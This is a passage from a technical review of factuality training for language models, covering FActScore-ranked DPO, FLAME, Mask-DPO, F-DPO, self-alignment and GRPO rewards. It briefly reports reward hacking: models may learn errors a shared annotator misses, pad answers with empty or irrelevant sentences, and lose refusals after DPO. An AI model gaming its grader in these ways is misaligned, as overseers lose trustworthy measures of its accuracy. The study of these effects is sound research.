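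Llama-2-chat got 25.2% of its biography claims and 36.4% of its medical claims wrong. Training on pairs ranked by FActScore cut these error rates to 10.5% and 21.7%, reductions of 58% and 40%. FActScore both ranked the pairs and graded the results, but the human ratings reported earlier confirm a large improvement for the Llama-1 version. Ranking by confidence was less dependable. On medical questions, it raised Llama-1's share of correct claims only from 63.0% to 64.2% and increased the number of errors per answer.

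The gains were smaller when Tian and colleagues applied the recipe to Llama-2-chat. Its share of correct claims rose from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% on medical questions, so the error rates fell by 33% and 13%. Developers now put almost every chatbot through training like Llama-2-chat's before tuning it for factuality, so these figures are a better guide than 58% and 40%, although all of them come from small models that are now three years old.

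The tuned models also wrote in a plainer style. GPT-4 rated their text less conversational than the fine-tuned model's in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2. Some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

Tian and colleagues then added DoLa to the models they had tuned with FActScore. For Llama-1, the share of correct claims rose from 81.2% to 86.4% on biographies and from 70.7% to 76.7% on medical questions. For Llama-2, it fell from 89.5% to 86.5% on biographies and rose from 78.3% to 79.4% on medical questions. Tian and colleagues suggest that tuning and decoding may work through complementary mechanisms. However, both clear gains came from Llama-1, the only model family that DoLa clearly improved on both tests in a later study by Da Silva and colleagues. The combination is therefore unlikely to do much for current models.

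### Who should write the responses

Two research groups built preference pairs in which the preferred answer came from a model with documents in its prompt. Such answers are more accurate than those written without documents, but both groups ended up with a model that made more errors than before.

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs from three sources. A separate model, ANAH-v2, labelled each sentence as correct or incorrect. Their variant of DPO ignores incorrect sentences in preferred answers and correct sentences in rejected ones. The table shows results on 177 questions about topics absent from the training data.

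| Source of the training responses | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 461 | 476 | 49.19% | 19.4 |
| The trained model | 548 | 161 | 77.53% | 25.6 |
| Another model (InternLM2-7B) | 419 | 297 | 59.43% | 21.3 |
| The trained model, with the reference document in view for preferred answers only | 877 | 1,347 | 39.43% | 16.2 |

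After training on answers written with the document, the model wrote about 2,200 sentences on the test questions, up from about 940 before. It made more correct statements than any other version, but also nearly three times as many incorrect ones as it had before training. Gu and colleagues suggest that the damage may come from using different prompts for the two responses in a pair.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had already seen the same effect with Llama-2-7B. Adding retrieved passages to the prompt raised the model's FActScore on biographies from 39.1 to 55.4. They then used these biographies as the preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers. After training on these pairs, the model scored only 23.5 without passages, and its errors per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9. Training on the model's own samples, ranked by FActScore, gave a score of 41.6.

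Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to facts the model has not learned. If a training document gives the exact birth date of an obscure painter, reweighting does little to teach the model that date, because the model initially assigns it almost no probability. But the pairs do teach the model that biographies with exact dates are better. When it later writes about another obscure painter without a document, it is more likely to make up a date.

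A third explanation is that DPO learns any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers, including differences in style. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) studied this in a model already trained on texts containing the new facts, using reference answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected. In about two thirds of the pairs, the rejected answer was also factually correct and differed only in features such as length and wording. Standard DPO made these correct answers less likely and did not improve accuracy. Missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause in this case, because the model had already learned much of the material.

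To fix this, they use a judge model to find the pairs that differ only in style, then reverse the preference in those pairs. If a share p of the pairs contains a factual difference, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3. The factual pairs then contribute 2 × 1 to the pressure towards the reference style, and the reversed pairs contribute −3 × 2/3, so the total is zero. This cancellation assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair, and it is exact only at the start of training. With the same reference answers, this version did improve accuracy.

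Gu and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the three explanations, because adding a document changes the prompt, the available facts and probably the style at once. All three are reasons to sample both responses from the model being trained, with the same prompt. The two responses then draw on the same knowledge and have a similar style, so a difference in score is more likely to reflect which facts the model happened to get right. Pairs from another model are an intermediate case, because they have no mismatch within the pair, but many of their errors are probably ones that the trained model would rarely make.

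Tian and colleagues did not quite follow this practice. They describe sampling the answers from Llama-1-7B, although they also trained Llama-2. The preliminary fine-tuning on those answers probably reduced the mismatch.

The choice of scorer also affects the result. Gu and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train one model on pairs ranked by FActScore and another on pairs ranked by ANAH-v2. The model trained on ANAH-v2 pairs scored higher under both graders, by 68.4% to 56.8% when ANAH-v2 graded the results and by 23.4% to 22.7% when FActScore did. The second comparison is more convincing because it does not favour ANAH-v2, but the difference is much smaller.

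### Separating factual requests from the rest

A general assistant also has to write stories and give advice, where a factuality score means little. FLAME therefore prompts the model to classify each instruction as fact-based, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, or not fact-based, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

The classification changes both stages of training. In fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues use the pretrained model's own answers for fact-based instructions and human-written answers for the rest. This avoids teaching the model to state facts it doesn't know. Because the pretrained model has not yet learned to follow instructions, they include five similar instructions with their human-written answers in the prompt.

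The DPO stage uses two kinds of preference pairs. For all instructions, the model grades its own responses for how well they follow the instruction. For fact-based instructions, a retrieval-based scorer also picks the most and least factual of four responses as a pair. The method discards a factuality pair if its two responses differ by more than 0.5 on the five-point instruction-following scale, so that training on these pairs doesn't teach the model to write less helpful answers.

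The next table shows the results for Llama-2-70B. The win rate is the share of 805 varied instructions on which a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answer to the one from the model in the second row.

| Training | Win rate | Biography FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| The same, then instruction-following pairs | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
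| The same, then factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| The same, then both kinds of pairs | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| Full FLAME | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |
| Llama-2-chat | 66.2% | 33.2 | 23.4 / 43.6 |

Training on instruction-following pairs alone made the answers more helpful but added 8.2 errors per biography. Training on factuality pairs alone reduced the errors but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. Full FLAME matched the win rate of standard training and raised FActScore by 5.6 points, with slightly more correct claims and 6.5 fewer incorrect ones. The pretrained model, prompted with five example biographies, still scored higher, at 53.1. FLAME therefore recovers only part of the precision lost in assistant training, though its biographies contain far more correct claims than the pretrained model's 15.3.

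Lin and colleagues also created factuality pairs for every instruction. When they started from the model fine-tuned on human answers, this raised FActScore from 45.0 to 46.8 but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%, so classifying instructions mainly preserves helpfulness. When the model also decided which sentences needed checking, so that the scorer could skip phrases like "Of course", FActScore fell to 42.9, probably because the model misclassified many sentences.

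Taking every pair of responses with a clear difference in factuality, instead of only the best and worst responses to each prompt, increased the number of factuality pairs from 3,315 to 5,126 but left FActScore almost unchanged.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a language model to pick out fact-seeking questions from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, but many of the questions it picked were poor. They instead had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions, using real conversations and known factual questions as examples.

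### Letting the model rank its own responses

Self-alignment replaces the reference documents with the model's own estimates of factuality. Zhang and colleagues rank each prompt's responses by the probability the model assigns to their claims being true. They treat a top share of the responses as preferred and pair each of these with every remaining response. Taking the top three of ten responses gives 21 pairs, compared with 45 under Tian and colleagues' method. Self-alignment still uses GPT-3.5 to extract the claims and turn them into questions.

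Self-alignment raised Llama-2-7B's FActScore on biographies from 40.5 to 42.7 with the untrained judge, and to 46.5 after Zhang and colleagues trained the model to judge answers. Their reproduction of Tian and colleagues' confidence method also reached 42.7. With the trained judge, correct claims per biography rose from 8.8 to 12.1, but incorrect claims also rose from 12.7 to 14.4. The biographies became more precise only because they gained more correct claims than incorrect ones.

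The results on TruthfulQA are harder to interpret. The untrained judge could barely tell true answers from false ones on this test, yet training on its rankings raised multiple-choice accuracy from 28.9% to 43.2%, close to the 44.1% reached with the trained judge. Some of this gain probably comes from something other than better knowledge of what is true, such as practice with the answer format. The results for answers the model wrote itself are better evidence that the quality of the judge matters. The share of these answers that were both true and informative rose from 39.0% to 41.1% with the untrained judge and to 53.4% with the trained one.

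Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, do not use GPT-3.5. They sample 30 responses to a question, treat each sentence as a claim, and use a small embedding model to group sentences with similar meanings. A response gains one point for each sentence in a group of at least two and loses one point for each sentence that stands alone. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses form the preference pair. This takes 3.3 seconds per question, compared with about 23 minutes when GPT-4 extracts and checks the claims.

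Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues used self-alignment to train two small models on general factual questions. Phi-3-mini's FActScore on biographies rose from 41.7 to 51.8, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 55.9 to 58.0. FactAlign, a method that checks claims against Wikipedia during training, reached 47.1 and 57.1 on the same models. Self-alignment did better than FactAlign in three of four comparisons, but agreement between samples is only a proxy for truth. When the team repeated the procedure on the trained Phi-3 model, its responses agreed with one another more, but its biography score fell from 51.8 to 48.2. The team suspects that the model overfitted to the training questions.

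The same agreement score can also be used to choose among sampled responses at inference time. This raised the FActScore of Phi-3 without preference training from 42.9 to 45.7, well below the 51.8 that the trained model reached with a single response per prompt. Combining training and selection gave 54.0.

### Pairs of similar length

Removing unsupported statements usually makes a response shorter, so the preferred response in a factuality pair is often the shorter one. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that models trained with DPO learn this pattern and produce much shorter answers. Pairs based on general helpfulness can have the opposite effect. In the FLAME experiments, instruction-following pairs made biographies 22% longer, while factuality pairs made them 5% shorter.

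Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues tested whether brevity alone would improve accuracy by training Phi-3 to prefer the shortest response to each question over a random one. The number of claims per biography fell from 85 to 11, but the claims were no more accurate, with FActScore staying at about 43. Training the model to prefer the longest response gave a FActScore of 41.3.

Their own scoring rule also has a length bias, because it adds up points over sentences. If most sentences have no match in the other samples, each extra sentence tends to lower the score. Llama-3's preferred responses were longer than its rejected ones. Phi-3's samples agreed less often than Llama-3's, and its preferred responses were shorter than its rejected ones. To balance the lengths, they replaced some rejected responses with others chosen for their length. With 40% of them replaced, Llama-3's biography score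 rose from 57.3 to 59.7, but its claims per biography fell from 83 to 68. Phi-3's results changed little.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues control length more directly. They sample ten responses to each question and accept a pair only if it meets two conditions:

$$p_c - p_r > 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left|\,1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1$$

Here p is a response's factual precision, l is its length, and the subscripts c and r mark the preferred (chosen) and rejected responses. They take the qualifying pair with the largest difference in precision, and drop the question if no pair qualifies. The table gives an invented example with four responses.

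| Response | Length in words | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0.90 |
| B | 290 | 0.75 |
| C | 300 | 0.60 |
| D | 310 | 0.50 |

Without the length condition, the best pair would be A over D, which differ by 0.40 in precision but also by 190 words. The condition rules out every pair that includes A. Of the remaining pairs, B over D has the largest difference in precision, 0.25, and the two responses differ in length by only 6%. The rule accepts a smaller difference in precision to get a pair in which length is a weak indicator of which response is better.

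About 4,000 questions yielded 3,700 such pairs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used them to train the Llama-3.1-8B model that they had already fine-tuned on its most precise answers. Average precision over six benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 67.8%, and the number of supported claims per response rose from 17.5 to 25.7, slightly above the original model's 23.5. However, a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, down from 51.0% before DPO. Matching the lengths does not prevent the model from padding its answers with true but irrelevant statements.

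## What the preference loss does to true and false sentences

Matching the lengths of two responses removes one misleading difference between them, but each usually still mixes true and false sentences. DPO compares whole responses, so it can make a false sentence more likely just because the sentences around it are true.

### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the target distribution in the first section. Solving that formula for the reward gives

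$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They combine this with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge prefers one response to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. With the policy π in place of π*, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference:

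$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The preferred response is then 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The expression in brackets, called the margin, is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69.

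The gradient shows how a training step changes the model. With m for the margin, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each step pushes the log probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, with the same weight, βσ(−m). In the example, this weight is 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038, compared with 0.05 at the start of training. Pairs that the model already ranks clearly in the right order therefore have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

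The weight on a pair shrinks as its margin widens but never reaches zero. A factuality score always ranks the two responses in the same order, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. How far the model drifts from the reference model therefore depends on the training length and learning rate as well as β.

### A false sentence in the better response

Gu and colleagues point out that the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its sentences s_1, …, s_N:

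$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi(s_i \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}$$

The table splits the log-ratios of +2 and −3 between invented sentences about Yo-Yo Ma.

| Response | Sentence | Log-ratio | Push from DPO | Push from Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Ma plays the cello (true) | +1.5 | Up | Up |
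| Preferred | He was born in 1951 (false) | +0.5 | Up | None |
| Rejected | He has recorded tangos (true) | −1.0 | Down | None |
| Rejected | He trained as a flutist (false) | −2.0 | Down | Down |

DPO applies the same weight, 0.038, to all four sentences. It pushes up the probability of the wrong birth year and pushes down the probability of the true statement about tangos, because the loss does not depend on whether an individual sentence is true. DPO still improves factuality on average, since preferred responses contain a larger share of true sentences, but the sentences pushed in the wrong direction weaken the training signal.

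### Mask-DPO

Gu and colleagues' remedy, Mask-DPO, leaves those sentences out of the sums. With T_w for the true sentences in the preferred response, F_l for the false ones in the rejected response, and ρ_i for the log-ratio of sentence i, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mask}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{i \in T_w} \rho_i - \beta \sum_{j \in F_l} \rho_j\right)$$

In the example, only +1.5 and −2.0 remain. The margin is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, the sigmoid is 0.59 and the loss is 0.53. The weight on the two remaining sentences rises from 0.038 to 0.041.

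To build the pairs, Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and used the annotator ANAH-v2 to label each sentence for correctness. They took the answer with the largest share of sentences labelled correct as the preferred answer and the one with the smallest share as the rejected answer. They discarded pairs in which the preferred answer had no correct sentence or the rejected answer had no incorrect one, because masking would leave one side of the loss empty.

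A masked sentence stays in the context for later sentences. If a true sentence follows the wrong birth year, Mask-DPO teaches the model to write that sentence after the wrong year. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which concerns false descriptions of images, criticises Mask-DPO for neglecting this effect. In its experiments, the choice of masked context strongly affected the trained model. Training can also still change a masked sentence's probability, because all sentences depend on the same weights.

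The next table compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training, after ordinary DPO and after Mask-DPO on the same pairs. ANAH-v2 counts sentences over all 177 test questions, while FActScore counts claims per answer.

| Training | ANAH-v2: correct / incorrect | ANAH-v2: share correct | FActScore: correct / incorrect | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 / 476 | 49.19% | 5.95 / 21.29 | 19.43% |
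| DPO | 447 / 206 | 68.44% | 5.71 / 18.98 | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 / 161 | 77.53% | 5.90 / 18.59 | 25.56% |

Ordinary DPO removed more than half of the incorrect sentences but also some correct ones. Mask-DPO removed more errors and increased the number of correct sentences, as one would expect if ordinary DPO had been lowering the probability of true sentences. The mask accounts for about a third of the total improvement under either judge (9.1 of 28.3 points with ANAH-v2 and 2.1 of 6.1 with FActScore).

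The two judges differ much more on the size of the improvement. ANAH-v2 chose the training pairs and then graded the results, so the model may have learned to produce errors that ANAH-v2 fails to detect. This training did not use FActScore, so the 6-point gain in FActScore is better evidence that the answers improved.

The other 22 points may still be real. ANAH-v2 grades sentences and FActScore grades claims, and before training the average answer had about five sentences and 27 claims. FActScore also counts a claim without evidence as an error, which can keep scores low when the reference source has little on a topic. ANAH-v2 may be the more accurate judge here, since its developers trained it on questions of this kind.

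The counts suggest, however, that ANAH-v2 somewhat exaggerates the gain. According to ANAH-v2, correct sentences rose by 19% and incorrect ones fell by 66%. According to FActScore, correct claims did not rise and incorrect ones fell by only 13%. One possible reason is that sentences ANAH-v2 labels "No Facts" count as correct. Gu and colleagues print an answer from the trained model about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, which includes the line "Here are some key facts about hei-tiki". Such lines raise the share of correct sentences without telling the reader anything. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that using one annotator for both jobs risks reward hacking. Human ratings of a few hundred sentences would help show how much of the gain is real.

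As measured by ANAH-v2, selecting among the untrained model's answers can match a single answer from the trained model. Gu and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the untrained model and kept the one that ANAH-v2 rated highest, which gave a score of 73.4%. The trained model scored 70.7% with a single sampled answer and 89.8% with the best of 16. These figures have the same weakness, because ANAH-v2 both selected and graded the answers.

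### F-DPO: when the preferred answer is the false one

Mask-DPO starts from pairs of answers already ranked by factuality score. General preference data records which answer people or models preferred, and they sometimes prefer a false one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to "Canberra". Training on that pair with DPO would make the false answer more likely.

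Their method, F-DPO, labels each response h = 0 if it is factual and h = 1 if it is hallucinated. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then demands a larger gap from pairs that differ in factuality. With d for the difference between the two log-ratios, and h_w and h_l for the labels after any swap, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{F\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w)\,]\big)$$

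When both responses have the same label, F-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO. When only the rejected response is hallucinated, F-DPO subtracts λ from d. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend a λ of 100.

In the earlier example, where d is 5, setting β to 0.1 and λ to 100 makes the sigmoid's argument 0.1 × (5 − 100) = −9.5, and the loss rises from 0.47 to 9.5. The more important change is in the gradient, where the factor rises from 0.38 to almost exactly 1 and stays there until d approaches 100. F-DPO therefore keeps making large updates on factual pairs long after ordinary DPO's updates would have shrunk. This setting nearly removes the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found important, though only for those pairs. With λ at 20, the factor would be 0.82, and Chaduvula and colleagues report that F-DPO clearly outperforms ordinary DPO even at this λ.

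The table shows hallucination rates in per cent for the five models on which they tested the two changes separately.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO with swapping | Margin only | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
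| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

Qwen3-8B had the largest fall, from 42.4% to 8.4%. Ordinary DPO accounts for 12 points of that fall, but it made the other four models in the table worse. The margin usually helped more than swapping, though not on Gemma-2-9B. The margin-only results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three reported measures, which may be a copying error. Of the two models not in the table, Llama-3.2-1B improved from 43.2% to 30.0% and Gemma-2-2B worsened from 9.8% to 11.6%.

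The way Chaduvula and colleagues built their dataset limits what we can conclude from these numbers. They started with about 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label each response, using a strict prompt to count anything vague, incomplete or unverifiable as hallucinated. They also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 have one factual and one hallucinated response, 15,000 have two factual responses and 10,000 have two hallucinated ones. The planted errors may differ from those the trained models would make, which is the weakness of off-policy pairs described in the previous section.

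In the 10,000 pairs where both responses are hallucinated, F-DPO still makes one of the two responses more likely. Leaving these pairs out lowered the hallucination rate for two of the five models and raised it for the other three.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the results, on held-out prompts from the same collection. It had no reference documents, and its prompt described it as "NOT a harsh critic". A response counted as hallucinated only if it scored below 5 out of 10, so an answer with a few small errors could pass. The scores also reflected qualities other than truth. In one example, a refusal to explain how to break an agency's encryption scored 9 for factuality, while an answer that complied scored 1 because it promoted illegal acts.

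The same grader rated 49% of the original Qwen3-8B's answers as inadequately helpful, and 12% after F-DPO. Some of the apparent gain in factuality may therefore come from a general improvement in the answers. Chaduvula and colleagues compared the grader with human annotators on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8. This correlation supports the direction of the result more than its exact size, because the same model supplied both the labels and the grades.

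### Both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the first example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave a loss of 0.47. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss, although the preferred response is about a seventh as probable as it was before training.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works that observed this in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair. They call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

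Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, explain why the rejected response tends to dominate training. In their example, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The preferred response's log-ratio can rise to at most log(1/0.4) = 0.92, but the rejected response's can fall without limit. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by suppressing the rejected response, whatever happens to the preferred one.

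Razin and colleagues found displacement even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that token. Razin and colleagues attribute the displacement to the direction in which DPO moves this state, which is the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may favour a third token.

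A one-dimensional toy example shows the effect. Suppose the token vectors are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The direction for preferring "No" to "Never" is −1 − (−2) = +1. One step of that size changes the three logits by +1, −1 and −2. If the starting probabilities are 0.05 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.10 for "Never", they become 0.29, 0.68 and 0.03. "No" has moved further ahead of "Never", which lowers the loss, but the probability of "No" has fallen and that of its opposite, "Yes", has risen. The example ignores changes to the token vectors, which also occur in training.

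Factual questions raise the same problem because few answers are correct. Suppose a model gives Ma's birth year as 1955 with probability 0.40, 1951 with probability 0.30, and some other year with probability 0.30. After training on a pair that prefers 1955 to 1951, the probabilities might be 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, but the chance of a wrong year rises from 60% to 70%. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a similar reason for the drops in mathematics and reasoning performance that several studies found after DPO. The fall in the probability of "1955" would be harmless if that probability went to "in 1955" or "He was born in 1955" instead.

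The lost probability may also go to answers that the model already favours. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern, called squeezing, in the small model Pythia-410M, where both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. For a factual question, squeezing could make the model more likely to state a common misconception that neither response contains.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues use the model's internal states to measure how similar the two responses in a pair are. Training on the most similar pairs lowered the probability of the preferred responses, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. The number of words that differed did not predict the effect. In pairs with high similarity scores, the rejected response was often the longer one. Factuality pairs are often similar because both responses come from one model, and their rejected responses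 also tend to be longer. Sampling both responses from the trained model avoids the mismatches described in the previous section, but may make displacement more likely.

The clearest harm so far is in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of its own responses as data, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of many refusals. A factuality pair with two mostly true responses has a similar structure.

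The evidence for biographies is more reassuring. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the number of correct claims per biography despite any displacement. A biography can state the same facts in many ways, so a lower probability for one particular text matters little.

### Keeping the preferred answer likely

A common remedy is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, with a weight α. In the first example, DPO pushes the preferred response up with a weight of 0.038, and an α of 1 increases this to 1.038. Cho and colleagues warn that the added term then dominates training and can pull the model far from the reference model, but in their illustrations, α values of 0.1 or less did not fix the problem. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found that the preferred response's log-ratio, multiplied by β, stayed within about 0.07 of zero, while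 the rejected response's fell to −14.2. The term prevented most of the fall in the preferred response's probability, but almost all of the margin still came from suppressing the rejected response.

Another drawback for factuality is that the added term also raises the likelihood of every false sentence in the preferred response. DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model, has a similar effect. When Gu and colleagues tried it on their pairs, the model wrote 593 correct and 291 incorrect sentences, compared with 447 and 206 for ordinary DPO, so the share of correct sentences was slightly lower, at 67.1%. Applying Mask-DPO's labels to the added term should avoid rewarding the false sentences.

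Razin and colleagues found that the added term prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate further. This filter could hurt factuality because it would remove pairs of answers that differ only in a single date, and those pairs show most clearly which fact is wrong.

A team can detect displacement by recording the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses separately during training, since the margin between them doesn't show it. If the preferred log-ratio falls but the number of correct claims on held-out prompts holds steady, probability has likely moved to other true wordings. If the number of correct claims also falls, the team should stop training earlier or remove the pairs whose two responses are most similar.

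## Reinforcement learning with a retrieval-checked reward

DPO trains the model on preference pairs collected once, before training starts. As the model changes, those pairs become less representative of its current mistakes, and DPO keeps reinforcing any false sentence in a preferred response. Online reinforcement learning instead samples new responses from the current model at every step and scores them with a checker.

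### One step of online training

Each step has four parts:

1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A checker compares each response with retrieved documents, and a formula turns the result into a reward.
3. The training algorithm makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.
4. The updated model writes the responses for the next step.

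The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek published in 2024. It compares each response only with the other responses to the same prompt. If r_i is the reward of response i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Chen, Asai and colleagues sample eight responses to each prompt and give each a reward of 1 if the checker finds no error and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight are error-free, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The two error-free responses get an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and the other six get −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. A single error-free response would get +2.65, so GRPO reinforces error-free responses more strongly when they are rarer in the group.

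If all eight responses fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A model that succeeds 25% of the time on a prompt fails all eight attempts 10% of the time. At a success rate of 5%, this rises to 66%. All-or-nothing rewards therefore give the least guidance on obscure subjects, where models make the most errors.

A continuous reward, such as the share of supported claims, rarely gives all eight responses the same score. But dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences. If four responses score 0.50 and four score 0.52, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1, even though a difference of 0.02 could easily be a checker error. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing, which would give advantages of −0.01 and +0.01 in this example.

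GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the response, then adjusts the weights to increase the average of these products. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in a single update. The KL penalty limits the total drift from the reference model.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it lowers the probability of true sentences in a failed response, much as DPO does with rejected responses. New samples can partly correct this, because the same true sentences will also appear in responses that pass.

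### Ordinary rewards can increase hallucination

Reinforcement learning on other goals can make factuality worse. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that don't. Over six sets of questions, factual precision averaged 44.7% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that the reinforcement learning behind such models focused on mathematics and code and neglected factuality. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

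Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward. The share of incorrect claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 66.2% to 68.1% for Qwen3-4B. The rating depended little on accuracy. In one example, correcting a factual error raised it by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Errors on short questions, however, fell by about two percentage points for each model.

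Models trained to solve problems may also fail to identify problems that have no solution. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-4B identified only 5.5% of unanswerable mathematics problems. After training with a reward for refusing such problems, it identified 78.1%.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

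Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward with three terms, so that a model could not raise it just by writing less:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}\,]$$

- F is the number of supported claims in the answer, and T is the number of verifiable claims, both counted by VeriScore.
- λ is the weight on detail. The logarithm makes each extra supported claim worth less than the one before.
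- The last term adds μ if a judge prefers the answer to one that the original model wrote for the same question.

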